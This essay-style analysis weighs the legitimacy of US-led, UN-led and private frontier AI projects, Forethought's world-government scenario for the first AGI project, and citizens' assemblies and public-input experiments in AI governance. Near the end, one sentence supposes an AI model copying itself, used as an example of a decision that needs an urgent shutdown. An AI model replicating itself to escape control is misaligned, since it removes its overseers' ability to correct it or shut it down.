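Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard with five parts:

- Consent: democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to agree to the institution.
- Minimal moral acceptability: it doesn't persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence.
- Comparative benefit: it provides goods that people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
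- Integrity: its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals.
- Openness to challenge: it gives outsiders reliable information, justifies its decisions in public, and can change whom it answers to and for what.

The more of these conditions an institution meets, the stronger its claim to obedience, though failing one may be tolerable if the alternative is very bad. The standard is deliberately less demanding than justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support. So the project could still be legitimate even though Forethought admits that its list of founders is unjust.

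| | US-led allied project | UN-led project | Private companies under regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Real for the founders, doubtful for everyone else | Open to every democracy | Voters in the host country only |
| Moral acceptability | Depends on how members use the models and punish outsiders | Depends on limits for abusive governments | Depends on the host country's laws |
| Comparative benefit | Large if it slows the race | Largest if it worked, but it might never act | Fast innovation, but the race continues |
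| Integrity | Untested, with a wide gap between its aim and its membership | Mixed record | Companies can rewrite their own promises |
| Openness to challenge | Weak, because of secrecy | Strongest | Courts and journalists, but also trade secrets |

The standard fits companies imperfectly because they don't claim authority over states. But a few companies decide what the strongest models will refuse to do and who may use them, and these decisions affect people who never agreed to them.

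### How the three designs compare

Consent to the allied project would be weakest among the countries whose consent matters most. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a poor democracy joins the WTO voluntarily, given how much staying out would harm it. Forethought's proposal would cut countries that aren't in good standing out of all AI-related trade. If AI becomes as important as Forethought expects, refusing to join would hurt a country more than leaving the WTO, so Ghana's signature would be little evidence that it had joined voluntarily. The Netherlands and Japan would have more choice because the project needs their factories.

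A UN-led project could ask every democracy for its consent, but autocracies would have votes too. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) counts 88 democracies and 91 autocracies. On Buchanan and Keohane's view, the consent of autocracies adds no legitimacy, but it doesn't invalidate the consent of democracies. They also point out that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than outside one, which gives a small democracy a reason to prefer even a flawed UN body.

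None of the designs necessarily violates basic rights. The allied project could come close if its restrictions on "AI-related trade" covered medicines that AI had helped discover, because sick people would then suffer for their government's misconduct. Members of a UN project could use shared models against their own citizens or protect one another from criticism. Governments with poor human rights records have led UN bodies before, as Libya did when it chaired the Commission on Human Rights in 2003.

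An institution's legitimacy depends heavily on how much good it would do compared with the alternatives. The best argument for the allied project is that it would let developers slow down, but this argument would be weaker if a regulator could order the same pause, because the world would get the benefit without the monopoly. A UN project might do more good than either, if governments could agree to create it and to let it act. However, Forethought expects stalemate in the Security Council, which would prevent the project from providing any benefit even if its votes were fairly distributed.

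The UN's record on integrity includes the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government. The allied project has no record, but its stated aim would be to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity" while one country held most of the votes. If its models mainly enriched its members, the mismatch with that aim would count against its integrity. Companies can keep to their stated commitments more easily, since a developer that may rewrite a voluntary safety policy seldom has to break it.

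The last condition conflicts most with the work of a frontier lab. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet, and think outsiders may assume the worst. A lab guarding dangerous model weights has a good reason to restrict access. It could still admit security-cleared inspectors, who would report publicly on whether it had kept its own rules but would not describe its methods. Forethought's draft treaty has no provision for this.

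In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, object that the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, which wouldn't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

### The first AGI project as a world government

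Forethought's case for a coalition of democracies doesn't start from legitimacy in general but from an extreme possibility, that the first project to build AGI would end up governing the world. The argument has three steps:

1. Whoever builds AGI must decide whose instructions it follows. The simplest choice is the project's own board, which would then control the AGI and every system the AGI helped to build.
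2. If progress then sped up enough, the project would soon have superintelligence and could overpower any country that hadn't stopped it in time.
3. What happened next would be the project's choice. It might share power, but nobody could make it do so.

The conclusion fails if the speed-up is slow, ends early or depends on outsiders such as chip makers, because rivals would then have time to respond. It also depends on developers being able to make AGI obey anyone at all. Forethought presents the scenario as one possibility among several and its policy conclusions as tentative.

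A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army and can seize it. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A coalition would be harder to restrain, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful opponents outside. Forethought favours a coalition even though it considers that design the most likely to produce a world government, because it thinks a world government formed this way would be the least dangerous kind.

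One proposal is for several governments to develop AGI together instead of leaving it to a company. The argument for this is that companies' rules were never meant for political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Governments would probably take over a private project anyway, in a hurry and without allies. In a joint project, if one government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Under the proposal, votes would have fixed weights, because a country might otherwise gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The terms would be temporary, because people will design a better government once they have had more time to think and have AGI to help. Outsiders would get benefits and guarantees of sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the model weights or attack the data centres.

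Forethought argues against including every country partly because Washington would refuse to give up so much power. Its other arguments are more contentious. One is that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number by eight factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. Forethought infers that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding a dictator.

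That is plausible as a claim about the variety of opinions represented, but it is a poor measure of fairness. The nine founders together have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population, so the "one more factor of ten" is everyone else. People without a vote lose just as much even if a dictatorship would have excluded more people.

In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%, which is still high. Support for democracy is not the only concern, since democracies can also weaken. By one index that the Carnegie Endowment cites, the average person's level of democracy had fallen by 2024 to where it was in 1985. A coalition that was safe when it signed the treaty might no longer be safe by the time it built AGI.

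### Who can speak for the world

Critics object to governance by a small group on moral and practical grounds. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasts the June 2026 G7 summit, where heads of state met technology executives, with the UN's scientific panel, which all 193 member states set up. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* predicts that governance will fail if only "a small circle of experts and powerful states" designs it. Hausenloy and colleagues add that developing countries can't rein in large technology companies alone and are likely to suffer some of the worst damage.

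Buchanan and Keohane argue that democracies tend to be richer than other states and answer to their own voters, so a group of them can be fully accountable and still neglect the world's poorest people. The World Bank had this problem because it was highly accountable to its biggest donors.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is more representative. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, as IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported. A club of rich countries would probably miss that difference. But the Dialogue has no decision-making power, so powerful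 countries give up very little by accepting equal seats.

Concentration of power is a problem for every version of the project. Buchanan and Keohane's standard relies on journalists, campaigners and parliaments being able to criticise an institution and penalise its failures. Those running a project that could disarm every army would have no reason to fear these critics, as a UN trade official does. Openness to challenge would therefore be weakest when the project became powerful enough to need it, whether a world body or an alliance ran it. Any public check would have to be operating well before AGI.

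### Pacing AI by citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI development. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of the labs and national governments.

They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", a situation from game theory. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, which feeds everyone well. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down too, slowing is the better choice when:

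10 × *p* > 4, or *p* > 40%

Each country would comply without being forced if it had enough confidence in the other. Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification, which evaluators could supply, and a witness that all sides find credible.

The idea could fail if a country assigned a value of 12 to leading a rival that had slowed down. Racing would then be the better choice at every *p*, and no witness would change that. Trump's refusal in September to give up the American lead suggests that he sees the race this way. Landemore and Tang would reply that he underrates the danger to the leading country itself. An assembly might help persuade voters of that, but it couldn't order him to do anything.

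### How selection by lot works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which organisers invite a random sample, and members study the subject, deliberate and make recommendations. A large assembly has about 100 members who meet for around 20 days. Members don't need to win elections or please donors, and they have time to learn about a subject that few voters follow closely.

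A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery is not fully random, because people can decline to take part. For a Swiss assembly on AI in November 2025, the Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, reports in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) that 734 people answered its questionnaire and 24% of them were willing to take part. That is about 176 people, or 2.5% of those contacted, and 40 became members. Organisers can balance such a group by age and sex, but people willing to spend four days discussing AI may care more about it than the general public does.

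Lotteries help with the objection to small clubs. A global assembly of 105 people, drawn in proportion to population, would have about ten members from Forethought's nine founding countries and 95 from the rest of the world. But even a perfectly random sample of 105 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a 55–45 vote wouldn't show which side most people in the world would take. The members' reasons would be more useful than the vote count.

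### What experiments have found

AI companies began trying public input in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles against which a model judges its own answers. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's, casting about 38,000 votes on some 1,100 statements. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a constitution, which overlapped with its own by about half, and trained one model on each. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

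Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment showed that a developer can train a model on principles drawn from public input without making it less capable. But Anthropic chose the participants, all of them Americans, and translated their statements into principles. It also kept control of the constitution used for Claude, to which it later added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights.

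In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said at the start that the results would not bind its decisions.

Later exercises used deliberative polling, in which a representative sample reads balanced briefings, questions experts and talks in small groups before answering a survey. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to such uses if, for example, an agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

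These findings are sensible and would require little of the companies. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the forum's questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Those questions are too narrow for participants to conclude that companies should build agents more slowly.

A month earlier the same lab polled 202 Americans and 52 Coloradans about a Colorado law on AI, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people who hadn't deliberated. Unlike an ordinary assembly, a poll with control groups can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the week's news. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, in areas such as housing and health care. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the law isn't about generative AI, so the poll has little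 bearing on frontier development.

National assemblies have ranged more widely. The 40 members of the Swiss assembly produced 20 proposals, which the EPFL AI Center published in February 2026. In Canada, 100 people aged 17 to 23 met in four cities over seven months to draft proposals on AI and online harms (Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, *Gen(Z)AI*). The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes more than 80 public exercises on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. These exercises averaged about 2,500 participants, so many must have involved far more people than a citizens' assembly, in much less depth.

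The Global Citizens' Assembly, the closest thing to a world assembly, has discussed subjects other than AI. In January 2026 it brought together 105 people from more than 60 countries to deliberate on food and climate. They met online, while self-organised community assemblies let other people take part locally, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective*. Organisers paid the members, gave each a local host to help with translation, and split them into working groups by time zone. The assembly's *Global assemblies* reports that they agreed on 22 calls to action.

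The exercise shows that such a meeting is practical, which was not obvious. Rich Wilson, whose organisation Iswe helped found the assembly, wrote in DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) that discussions on AI would follow later in the year. In September a related campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, was still designing community assemblies.

### The weight of a result

None of these results were legally binding on developers or states. The first global assembly, held in 2021 with 100 members, presented a declaration at a UN climate conference. The UN secretary-general praised it, but Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026), although sympathetic, concedes that it had no effect.

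Advice can still matter if someone with power has agreed to act on it. An Irish citizens' assembly helped lead to the country's 2018 abortion law, but voters and parliament made the change. Without such backing, assemblies are easy to cancel. Swissinfo's *Are citizens' assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* reports that Geneva's cantonal parliament opposed one shortly before it was due to begin, when about 1,000 people had already registered, complaining that it lacked a "specific mandate".

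*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies et al., 2026) calls on the UN Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to create "docking points", fixed places in their procedures where officials must consider the conclusions of public deliberations. A joint lab could go further and promise to answer each recommendation publicly within, say, 60 days, explaining any refusal. That would satisfy Buchanan and Keohane's demand for public justification and leave the final decision with governments.

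An assembly's binding vote is harder to defend than an advisory one because nobody elected the members, nobody can remove them, and whoever writes the question and picks the experts strongly influences the answer. An assembly that needs about 20 days of meetings is also too slow for urgent decisions, such as whether to shut down a model that is copying itself. On secret matters, members without security clearance would have to rely on the lab's own account of the danger.

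An assembly is better suited to questions that don't need a quick answer, such as what values a model should have, which uses the lab should rule out, or how outsiders should share in the benefits. The founding treaty could require the lab to consult the assembly, and member governments could object if it didn't. Under Forethought's draft, though, the United States alone could block any penalty.
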